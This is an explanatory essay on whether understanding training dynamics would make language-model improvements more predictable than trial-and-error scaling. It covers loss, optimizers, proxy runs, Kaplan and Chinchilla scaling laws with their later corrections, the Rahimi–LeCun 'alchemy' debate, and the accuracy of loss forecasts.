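# Whether understanding training dynamics would make model improvements more predictable than trial-and-error scaling

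## How models are trained and what developers try to predict

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. The term *training dynamics* covers how the weights, the model's error and other internal quantities change from step to step during training. Developers can record all of these quantities, but they mostly cannot work out beforehand how a change to the training process will turn out, so they try changes on small models and scale up whatever works. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of deep learning theory, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write that the field found its training methods "largely through trial and error rather than first principles". They think this will change,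 but whether that would make improvements more predictable depends a good deal on what developers want to predict.

### What happens in a training run

The first stage is *pretraining*, which starts with random weights. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model goes through it, giving probabilities for each next token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a program then scores these predictions against the real text and adjusts the weights to make that text more likely, in the hope that the regularities the model absorbs will help with text it has not seen.

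The score is called the *loss*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss on the token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the probability is 0.20, the loss is 1.61. If more training raises the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39. Developers report the average over all tokens, which they call loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. The loss also measures compression, since a token with probability one quarter takes two bits to encode and a likelier token takes fewer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, therefore treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

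Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built a small open model, reports that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages. The next token in Wikipedia is easier to predict, so the model with the lower loss isn't necessarily more capable.

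To lower the loss, the training program computes a *gradient*: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols,

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the *learning rate*, the number that sets how far the weights move. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight whose gradient is 0.3 goes down by 0.0003. If the learning rate is too low, the run wastes computation. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and the loss may jump or never come back down. The program does not compute the gradient over the whole dataset, which would be far too slow, but over a sample called a batch, and the *batch size* is the amount of text in each sample. Larger batches give a less noisy gradient at a higher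 cost per step.

The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies the formula above to one random batch after another. Every weight has the same learning rate, so weights with small gradients barely move. Adam, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square. It divides the average gradient by the square root of the average square, so a weight with small but consistent gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

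Most developers use a version of Adam called AdamW. In a Hugging Face comparison of the settings of eight recent models, seven used it. AdamW adds *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks the weights. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.002% at every step, regardless of its gradient.

Settings like these, which a developer fixes before training and the model does not learn, are *hyperparameters*. A training run has many of them. In one of Hugging Face's configurations for a model with a billion weights, the learning rate climbs linearly to 0.0005 over the first 2,000 steps, then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that by step 20,000. Each batch holds about 1.5 million tokens, for some 30 billion in all. Adam's two running averages have their own settings, 0.9 and 0.95, and another setting caps the size of the gradient. Developers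 call these settings, together with the architecture, the mixture of data and the tokenizer, the *recipe*. Any part of the recipe might be wrong, and the parts interact.

After pretraining comes *post-training*, in which reinforcement learning now plays a large part. The model writes answers, a checking program or another model grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, and that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Kaplan also says that the loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry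 About the Vase, interprets figures that OpenAI had just released as showing that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages. If so, even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not have predicted most of the improvement in OpenAI's models over that period.

### Why decisions rest on small runs

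Developers cannot afford to find the best recipe by training the full model many times and comparing the results. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, which is small by current standards, but its main run occupied 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU hour, that run would cost roughly $400,000 to $800,000. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, for all purposes, according to the research group Epoch AI. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, describes large language models as models "trained only once".

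So developers use *proxy runs*, small and cheap training runs that stand in for the large one. One way to cut the cost is to keep the model at full size and stop early. Hugging Face tested some changes on its full 3-billion-weight model with 100 billion tokens of text, under 1% of the 11 trillion in the final run. The other way is to shrink the model. The Chinese developer of Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights, tried some of its ideas on a model with 3 billion. Hugging Face's standard test trained a model with a billion weights on 45 billion tokens. It took a day and a half on eight GPUs and cost roughly a thousandth as much as the main run.

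Developers start from a recipe that already works, change one thing, train a model, and compare the results. If the change helps, it becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Hugging Face ran more than 100 such comparisons for SmolLM3 because plausible arguments about training keep turning out wrong. For instance, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, perhaps because the papers' style is so narrow, even though one would expect them to be excellent training text.

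In Hugging Face's experience, a developer can confidently discard a change that does harm in a small proxy run, but needs longer runs or larger models to find out whether a change that helps there will still help later. Small tests also missed a problem that surfaced during SmolLM3's main run and forced the team to restart after a trillion tokens. Tests, debugging and the restart together took 161,280 GPU hours, more than half as much as the main run.

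Other companies' spending seems even more lopsided. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs behind OpenAI's released models took about 10% of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research computing in 2024. For two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public, the estimates are 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai), with wide error bars. Better prediction could reduce the remaining spending but not eliminate it, because it also covers basic research, the generation of artificial training data, and models that the companies trained but never released.

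### What "predictable" can mean

People who say that AI progress is predictable, or that it isn't, may have any of three different forecasts in mind.

The easiest prediction to make is about *a larger run with the same recipe*. A developer has trained several small models in one way and wants to know what loss a bigger one will reach. These predictions have been accurate enough that companies plan around them. Simon and colleagues report that, within one family of architectures, the final loss follows a simple formula, called a *scaling law*, based on model size, amount of data and *training compute* (the number of arithmetic operations in the run).

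Developers separately try to predict the effect of changing the recipe: whether a new optimizer, a new kind of layer or a cleaner dataset will lower the large model's loss, and by how much. They use the proxy runs to make these forecasts. Most people who talk about improving a model mean something closer to changing the recipe than to training a bigger one.

Other forecasts concern *progress over calendar time*, such as how good the best models will be in a year. Epoch AI makes what it calls a "naive forecast" by fitting a line to the capabilities of leading models and extending it. That line combines the effects of budgets, chips, data and new ideas, so a developer could be excellent at the other kinds of forecast and still get the date wrong. The rate of progress can also change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from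 OpenAI's figures that the loss of the company's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the later rate by a factor of about seven.

### Fitted curves and known mechanisms

A forecast can come from fitting a curve to past results or from knowing what produces those results.

Suppose a team trains models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights, all with the same recipe, and gets losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.72. The first tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by 0.80 and the next by 0.48, which is 60% as much. If that pattern holds, another tenfold increase will lower the loss by 60% of 0.48, or 0.29, and a model with 10 billion weights will reach 2.43. The team trains that model and gets 2.44. It predicted the loss to within 0.01 without needing to know why the losses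 fall in this way.

Now a colleague proposes a new optimizer. At 10 million weights it gives a loss of 3.90, an improvement of 0.10. The existing curve doesn't show what it will give at 10 billion, because every point on the curve came from the old optimizer. The old pattern implies a floor of 2.00 that the loss approaches as models grow, and the new optimizer may have the same floor. If it does, and the distance to the floor also shrinks at the old rate, to 60% with each tenfold increase in size, the large model will reach 2.41, a gain of only 0.02. If the distance shrinks to 55% each time, the result is 2.32, which would be a major advance. If it shrinks to 65%, the result is 2.52, worse than with the old optimizer. The measurement at 10 million weights is equally consistent with all three results.

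The team could train more models with the new optimizer and fit a second curve, which would be a better organized form of trial and error. Or it could find out what causes the gain. If the cause was a badly chosen learning rate for the old optimizer at the smallest size, the team could use that mechanism to predict, without a large run, that proper tuning would eliminate the gain.

Practitioners found that with SGD they could double both the learning rate and the batch size, halve the number of steps, and follow nearly the same path through training. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists later derived this rule by treating SGD as an approximation to an equation for motion under random noise. Others extended the derivation to Adam-like optimizers and found that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size. So a developer who makes batches four times larger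 should multiply the learning rate by four under SGD but only by two under Adam. Someone who had only fitted the SGD rule to experiments would have had no reason to expect this difference. The derivation is limited, however, because it relies on the steps being small.

In practice most methods mix the two sources. The scaling law is mostly a fit. Simon and colleagues compare it to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers had before they could explain them, and say that no existing theory can reliably derive the law's exponents from the data and the architecture. By contrast, theorists have derived rules for carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one, but developers still have to search for the small model's best learning rate. It seems more useful to ask how much a given forecast relies on each source than to sort methods into two groups.

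To judge any such forecast, it is enough to know what someone predicted in advance, over what range, from what knowledge, and with what error. Predicting in advance matters here because the invented team's curve has three adjustable numbers and would have passed exactly through its three starting points in any case, so only the fourth model tested it. The team predicted across a factor of ten in size, using only a fitted pattern, with an error of 0.01. That is accurate enough for deciding whether to pay for the large model, but it is half the effect the team is looking for when choosing between two optimizers that differ by 0.02 at that size.

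## The argument for understanding training, and the objections

From one small test, the invented team could not work out whether to adopt its new optimizer. Some researchers think that developers could answer such questions if they knew why training succeeds or fails. Their argument has four premises:

1. Fitted trends hold only while the recipe stays the same.
2. Large improvements come from changing the recipe.
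3. Whether a change works depends on mechanisms in training.
4. Researchers can learn those mechanisms well enough, and soon enough, to beat trying things out.

If all four are true, understanding training would make improvements more predictable than trial and error does.

The premise about fitted trends is fairly likely to be true. Simon and colleagues think a scaling law's exponents may depend on the architecture, the optimizer and the data, so changing any of these could change the curve. But the developer can then fit a new curve, so this premise alone gives the argument little support.

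The argument depends most on its last premise, which compares theory with trial and error, a method that is hard to beat. Small tests are so cheap that a theory that only predicted their results would save almost nothing. A useful theory would need to predict what small tests miss, especially whether a gain will persist in a much larger model, before someone else finds out by paying to train one. One could accept the other three premises and still doubt that a theory will do this.

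### The case for a theory of training

The most developed case that researchers will come to understand training is the survey that Simon and colleagues published in April 2026. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, after branches of physics such as statistical mechanics, which can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Learning mechanics would describe averages over many weights and examples and make numerical predictions that experiments could contradict. They want it to guide the design of models, "replacing trial and error with more reliable principles". They hope it will leave developers with far fewer hyperparameters to tune and give them tools for predicting how a dataset will perform.

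Researchers can observe the whole training process, an advantage that few sciences have. The obstacle is that the interactions are complex, but the survey presents five kinds of evidence that simple patterns underlie them.

When theorists remove all the nonlinear steps from a network, they can often calculate its whole course of learning with pencil and paper. Such a network learns the components of a task one after another, beginning with those that stand out most strongly in the data. Similarly, ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

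Theorists have also studied an idealized network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, and found that it trains in one of two ways, depending on how they scale its output. Simon and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a finite network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew a lot and lined up with those of the three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss still fell. The large multiplier turns small changes in the weights into big changes in the output, so the network can fit the data without reorganizing itself. This is a prediction from a known mechanism, although the network is tiny.

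The remaining evidence comes mainly from experiments. Loss follows scaling laws, and in some kinds of training the *sharpness* of the loss surface, meaning its largest curvature, settles at a level that the learning rate determines. This evidence also includes the rules for carrying a learning rate from narrow models to wide ones, called *maximal update parametrization* (μP). Different networks often perform alike. For example, convolutional networks and transformers have quite different architectures, but they do about equally well on images when they get the same computing budget, amount of data and training settings.

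These results differ a lot in how much they help predict improvements. Networks without nonlinear steps lack much of what makes real ones useful. μP comes closest to supporting the argument, because it lets developers skip a search that would be very expensive at full size. The harder questions are still open, and developers who have to choose an optimizer this year can't wait for the answers. Simon and colleagues list ten problems they expect the theory to solve within a decade, including how to calculate a scaling law's exponents in advance and why some optimizers work better than others.

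The survey also describes a conjecture that would matter a good deal for small tests if true. Many theorists believe that a practical network is a rough, finite approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a coarse grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Making the network bigger would then mostly reduce the approximation error. A proxy run would be a coarser version of the large run, and a theorist might be able to calculate how far off it is. No one has proved this conjecture or even stated it precisely, but Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit from finite size would refute it if developers could not get that benefit any other way.

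In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make a second, broader case for understanding training. They want researchers to predict the results of training, then to intervene in runs that are going wrong, and eventually to design training to reliably produce the properties they want. They concede that someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by searching through enough of them, without understanding either. If so, the need for understanding has to be shown case by case.

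In one of their cases, researchers tried to forecast which passages a large language model would memorize from its training data. Partly trained copies of the model predicted this better than smaller, fully trained models did, which suggests that the course of training holds information that comparing finished models misses. The forecasts were still not good enough, and the problem remains open.

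### Computing power and the Bitter Lesson

Most objections to the argument concede that understanding would help with prediction and dispute only whether it is worth the effort. One of them disputes the premise that large improvements come from changing the recipe. They may come from computing power instead, in which case the details of the recipe hardly matter in the long run. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation" work best by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years building in human knowledge of chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

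The losing methods in these examples relied on knowledge of the subject matter. It is hard to see why that should count against knowledge of how training works, since the general methods Sutton recommends are search and learning. Most of the winning methods were also new. Go programs, for example, needed a way to learn from playing against themselves before more computing power could help them much. The history therefore fits the premise rather well, though the changes that last are those that let a system use more computation.

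The same is true of language models, where more computing power helps only if nothing else is holding the model back. The optimizer has to keep making progress, and Simon and colleagues note that Adam and a newer optimizer called Muon consistently outperform SGD on large language models. The architecture has to keep signals at a steady size as they pass through the layers, or they explode or fade away and training stalls. The data has to contain patterns that a small model misses and a larger one can learn. A larger model can also bring new obstacles. For example, if a programming error leaks a trace of the next token into the input, a small model may be unable to exploit it, while a large one learns to rely on it and becomes useless.

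This is good evidence that training recipes matter and that they work through mechanisms. But it gives some reason to doubt that theory will beat trial and error, because developers removed most of the obstacles by trying things.

Sutton also argues in his essay that human knowledge and computation need not conflict but tend to in practice, because researchers have limited time and "time spent on one is time not spent on the other". This objection is harder to answer. A developer might accept the whole case for learning mechanics and still get more from buying processors.

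### A theory of data instead

Another objection is that outcomes do depend on mechanisms, but the important ones are in the data. If convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well, the differences between them can't explain much. Simon and colleagues report a stronger example from image generation, where two different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. Many proposed explanations of scaling laws also rely on the structure of the data.

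A commenter on *Quick Paper Review*, a critical review of the survey, took this further. The commenter argued that theorists now have a sophisticated account of learning but still struggle to connect it to the largest models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The reviewer was not convinced, replying that a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so the learning process must matter as well. The reviewer also asked why anyone should expect more from a theory of data if a theory of learning has been of little practical use.

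Simon and colleagues answer that the field needs both, and they count a theory of data as part of their project. That seems right, but it makes the project considerably larger, because the theory of data has barely begun. In the commenter's example, anyone can see that writing Ruby code is more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it is not clear how anyone would work that out in advance given only a way to compute the loss on each task. A developer who wants to know how a new dataset will affect a model needs answers to questions like this.

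If this objection is right, understanding can still help prediction, but even a perfect theory of optimizers would leave a developer unable to predict much of what matters.

### Alchemy, steam engines and flight

The dispute about whether practitioners need to understand their methods is older than large language models. In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an earlier paper written with Ben Recht. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy", according to the AI news site Synced (2017), meaning that researchers had many tricks that worked but little idea why.

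Facebook's Yann LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers built telescopes before there was a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and airplanes before aerodynamics. Blaming the field for lacking a theory, LeCun wrote, was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz". He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it has practical importance.

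LeCun also thought the demand for theory had already done harm. Neural networks worked but had no mathematical guarantee that training would converge, so researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favor of methods that had one. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight while knowing they are somewhere else.

Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important. He said the field lacked simple experiments and simple theorems that people with good intuitions could use to teach everyone else, and that a shortage of theory was not the problem. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they used "rigor" mainly to mean better experiments, of the kind a physicist runs to isolate a cause, as opposed to "trying things until they work".

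One of their own examples illustrates their point, though not as they intended. In the talk, Rahimi cited a case in which training broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers, as a sign that the training method was fragile. A colleague then traced the failure to an ordinary software bug. The change had rounded one of Adam's settings from 0.999 to 1. At that value, Adam's running average of squared gradients never takes in a new gradient, and the program ends up dividing by zero. Finding the bug didn't require a theory of deep learning, and once someone knew the mechanism, they could predict exactly which runs would fail.

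They also described a problem for predicting improvements. Practitioners adjust architectures until existing optimizers can train them, so a new optimizer that reduces training error faster can still do worse on fresh data. If that is common, a small test of an optimizer partly measures how well it fits architectures that people chose to suit older optimizers.

Both sides use historical comparisons. LeCun cites steam engines and airplanes to excuse the lack of a theory. Simon and colleagues cite the same machines because the theory eventually came and, in the case of flight, led to better aircraft. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a 2018 blog post on the dispute, adds cryptography, which the writer also likens to alchemy before Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman. These cases suggest that understanding can take a long time to arrive. Carnot published his theory of heat engines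 in 1824, 55 years after Watt patented an improved steam engine. None of the cases suggests that understanding fails to help with prediction.

Flight is the more useful comparison because systematic measurement came between trial and error and theory. According to Biderman and colleagues, early designers adjusted their wings by trial and error until the Wright brothers measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel and compiled tables of the results. Biderman and colleagues say flight became a predictable branch of engineering only after a full theory was developed later, but the tables were good enough for the first airplane. Scaling laws look a lot like those tables, so developers may get much of the predictability they want from better measurement of this kind, whether or not a theory follows.

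LeCun's story about neural networks is more damaging to the argument than the steam engine example, because in that case theory made predictions worse. The convergence theorems were correct, but people wrongly concluded that a method without a guarantee would not work. Simon and colleagues seem to have learned from this, since they prefer accurate predictions of what usually happens to worst-case guarantees, and they want to check every major result with experiments.

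### The record of theory and the complexity of models

The most direct objection to the fourth premise is that decades of theoretical work on neural networks have given practitioners very little. *Quick Paper Review* says this research has so far mainly led to more research, most of it explaining facts people already knew. The reviewer allows one notable exception, hyperparameter-scaling rules such as μP, but adds that one could find these by experiment or derive much of them from a simple toy model. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theory had not helped them with large language models. These conversations are weak evidence, and the reviewer became slightly more positive soon afterwards, having read more of the papers the survey cites.

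Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning has worked well only for a short time, that researchers now have far more to measure, and that physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists have joined the field. They also point out that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These are reasons to expect a theory eventually, but they do little to show that it will come soon enough to compete with trial and error.

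The survey also lists ways theory is already useful, including optimizers that grew out of theoretical ideas. But why some optimizers work better than others "remains fundamentally unclear," according to the same survey. Researchers seem to have taken ideas from theory and then found by experiment that they worked. A good source of ideas makes trial and error more efficient, which may be very valuable, but it doesn't by itself make results predictable.

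Sceptics also argue that large models are too complex for a theory, the only objection here that denies that understanding could deliver the predictions at all. Simon and colleagues answer with the example of fluid in a pipe. Nobody can easily calculate the path of a turbulent flow, but an engineer can predict whether the flow will be turbulent by combining the pipe's diameter with the fluid's speed, density and viscosity into a single number, the Reynolds number. Similarly, a developer might learn whether a run will be stable without being able to calculate the final weights. Biderman and colleagues add that thermodynamics and genetics make good predictions about processes with a large random element.

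This answer is convincing for loss, which is an average over an enormous number of tokens, but much less so for particular behaviors. Biderman and colleagues cite work on models that are close to acquiring an ability, where random variation between runs can be enough to split them into distinct groups that generalize differently. In such cases, a theory of training could at best give the odds of each result. They also describe the simple-sounding problem of getting an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they actually work in it. Matching the share of women in the training images to the real share doesn't work, and no current training method reliably produces the intended result.

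Researchers have found mechanisms behind some behaviors despite this complexity. In one study that Biderman and colleagues describe, researchers noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of sentence structure shortly before their grammar improves. They then changed when the representation developed and confirmed that it led to the improvement. This is the sort of controlled experiment Rahimi and Recht had asked for, and it identified a cause rather than a trend. Developers cannot yet use this result to predict when a much larger model will acquire some other skill.

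### Leaving the research to AI

One objection to building a theory is that AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that scientists working with AI are more likely to make breakthroughs than AI alone, and that people will need a theory they can read if they are to oversee AI systems. *Quick Paper Review* finds this the weakest of their replies, largely because the reviewer doubts that present theory is useful. Biderman and colleagues worry that automated research that produces better models but no explanations will speed up the supply of systems whose failures developers don't understand.

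Neither reply fully addresses predictability, which does not depend on whether a person or a machine has the understanding. AI agents that run experiments make trial and error cheaper, which raises the standard a theory has to meet. But they could also find mechanisms faster than people do, and test them. The objection therefore questions only whether people should do the work, not whether understanding helps prediction. The original difficulty also remains, because the final run costs the same whoever plans it.

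## Forecasting a large model's loss from small runs

The invented team drew its curve through models that differed only in size. Real developers also choose how much text to train on, and extra computing power can pay for either. The formula that most scaling laws now use covers both. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modeled the final loss as

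L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants. To fit them, a program searches for the values that bring the formula closest to the losses of models that researchers have already trained.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the penalty for learning from a limited amount of text in a limited number of steps. The exponents determine how fast the penalties shrink as N and D grow. With α = 0.34, multiplying the number of weights by ten reduces the size penalty by 54%.

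Theory suggested the form of this equation, but its numbers came from experiments. In very simple two-layer networks, the size penalty should shrink as 1/√N, so α would be 0.5, and theory also puts a limit of 0.5 on β. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and estimated that α = 0.34, β = 0.28, E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

These constants let us compare two of DeepMind's models. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the two runs used roughly the same amount of computation. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. For Gopher, the penalties are 0.052 and 0.251, which gives about 1.99. Gopher's predicted loss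 is higher because training on less text raised it by more than the model's larger size lowered it.

The formula also gives the best way to split a computation budget between weights and tokens. Adding 1% to the weights takes as much extra computation as adding 1% to the tokens. The first lowers the loss by about 1% of α times the size penalty, and the second by about 1% of β times the data penalty. The developer should move computation toward the larger gain until the two are equal. For Gopher, adding 1% to the tokens would have lowered the loss about four times as much as adding 1% to the weights.

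### Two rules for spending a computing budget

DeepMind's result contradicted an earlier rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. The paper found that the best model size grew roughly as the 0.73 power of compute. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The rule helped determine the size of GPT-3, and developers went on building larger models while still training most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

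Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In one, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine fixed computing budgets, giving the smaller models more text. At each budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best size grows with compute, so size and text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly three for ten times the compute. Their estimates work out at around 20 tokens per weight.

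They then used the rule to predict that the best model at Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times the largest of the nine, would have between 40 and 70 billion weights. They trained one with 70 billion and called it Chinchilla. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of a varied collection of text. On an exam-style test called MMLU, it answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

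Not all of this improvement came from the new split. Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Gopher's Adam, and stored its weights more precisely during training. These changes alone clearly lowered the loss of a test model with 680 million weights. A comparison at a smaller budget gives cleaner evidence for the new split. For 10^21 operations, the 2020 rule recommended about 4.7 billion weights and the new one about 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each size with the same batch size and learning rate, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

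### A clean fit with a flaw in it

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the 2020 rule was wrong mainly because of the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had hardly begun to fall at the relevant budgets. This explanation was plausible, but nobody had checked whether it accounted for the difference between the 2020 rule and theirs.

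Porian, Wortsman and colleagues checked it with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million weights, then corrected one suspected flaw at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets. The exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with compute, and R² measures how closely the data points follow the fitted line, where 1 is an exact fit.

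| Training setup | Exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 0.999 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 0.993 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.997 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run made little difference, and the exponent in the last row reached DeepMind's value without any decay. Three other flaws explained nearly all of the gap.

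One was an error in counting computation. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible token. Leaving it out understated the total by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest, because the layer makes up a much larger share of a small model.

Another flaw was the length of the warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate climbs to its full value. It lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which at small budgets was longer than the best run would otherwise have been. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warmup. This inflated the best amount of text at small budgets, so that amount seemed to grow only slowly with compute, and the best model size seemed to grow fast.

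The last flaw was in the optimizer settings. Every batch contained 524,288 tokens, so the small models received only a few hundred weight updates. Smaller batches fixed this, but they needed different learning rates and a longer running average in Adam.

The fits had an R² of 0.999 throughout, which shows that the measurements lie close to a line but not that the training recipe was sound. Correcting the warmup, batch size and learning rate lowered the loss a lot for small models and only slightly for large ones. Because the flaws affected small models more, they changed the line's slope but left it straight. More runs with the same recipe would only have made researchers more confident in the wrong exponent. An error in the exponent has a large effect in a long extrapolation. Over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.835 makes the best model about 2,200 times larger, while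 an exponent of 0.497 makes it about 97 times larger.

Someone who knew what the warmup was doing to the small models could have predicted the direction of the error, which seems to support the value of understanding training. But DeepMind found the better rule by running better experiments, two years before anyone had correctly explained the gap, and its own explanation was mostly wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a similar explanation, attributing the 2020 result to measurements from early in training, before the models had converged.

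DeepMind's paper also had a flaw, in its fitting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the published constants implied about 70 tokens per weight for a model like Chinchilla, whereas DeepMind had used 20, the ratio its other two methods supported. DeepMind's stated uncertainty was also far too small, since an estimate that precise would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

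Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. They refitted the formula and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. One of DeepMind's lead authors then confirmed that the original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even worse.

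With the corrected constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a gap less than half as large as before. Adding 1% more weights would now lower Chinchilla's predicted loss by almost the same amount as adding 1% more tokens, and under the formula these two gains are equal at the best split. The corrected fit therefore agrees with the 20-token rule, so the earlier disagreement came from the constants rather than the formula.

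Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the model sizes in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2% from those calculated from the architectures it lists. Both sets of sizes give the same 20-token rule. They then deliberately distorted the sizes to test the rule. Multiplying every size by the same number changed the recommended ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed amount to every size made the ratio drift as budgets grew, because a fixed amount is a larger share of a small model's size. Omitting the last layer in 2020 was much the same kind of error.

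### How accurate the forecasts are

The best-known forecast of a large model's loss is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to the company's 2023 technical report, its researchers fitted a curve that flattens toward a minimum loss to results from smaller models, which were trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and tested it on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. The formula's only variable was compute, and the researchers did not need to explain why loss falls in order to use it.

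One success by a company that had planned its small runs for this purpose doesn't show how well the method usually works. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected losses from 485 published models in more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to them. For each family, they fitted the formula to all but the largest model, then compared the predicted loss for that model with its actual loss. The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. Assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one gave an average error of 18%, so the fits are informative.

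An error of 4% is too large for many decisions. On a loss of 1.94 it is about 0.08, which is more than the difference the original formula predicted between Chinchilla and Gopher. The invented team's two optimizers differed by less than 1%. Choshen and colleagues argue that 4% is about the best anyone should expect, because otherwise identical models that start from different random weights can differ by up to 3.5%, and they found no widely adopted change to training that had been justified by a smaller gain. They also note that a comparison can be more accurate than the two forecasts behind it if both are wrong in the same direction. But a developer can't usually count on that when a change affects small and large models differently, as the flaws in the 2020 recipe did.

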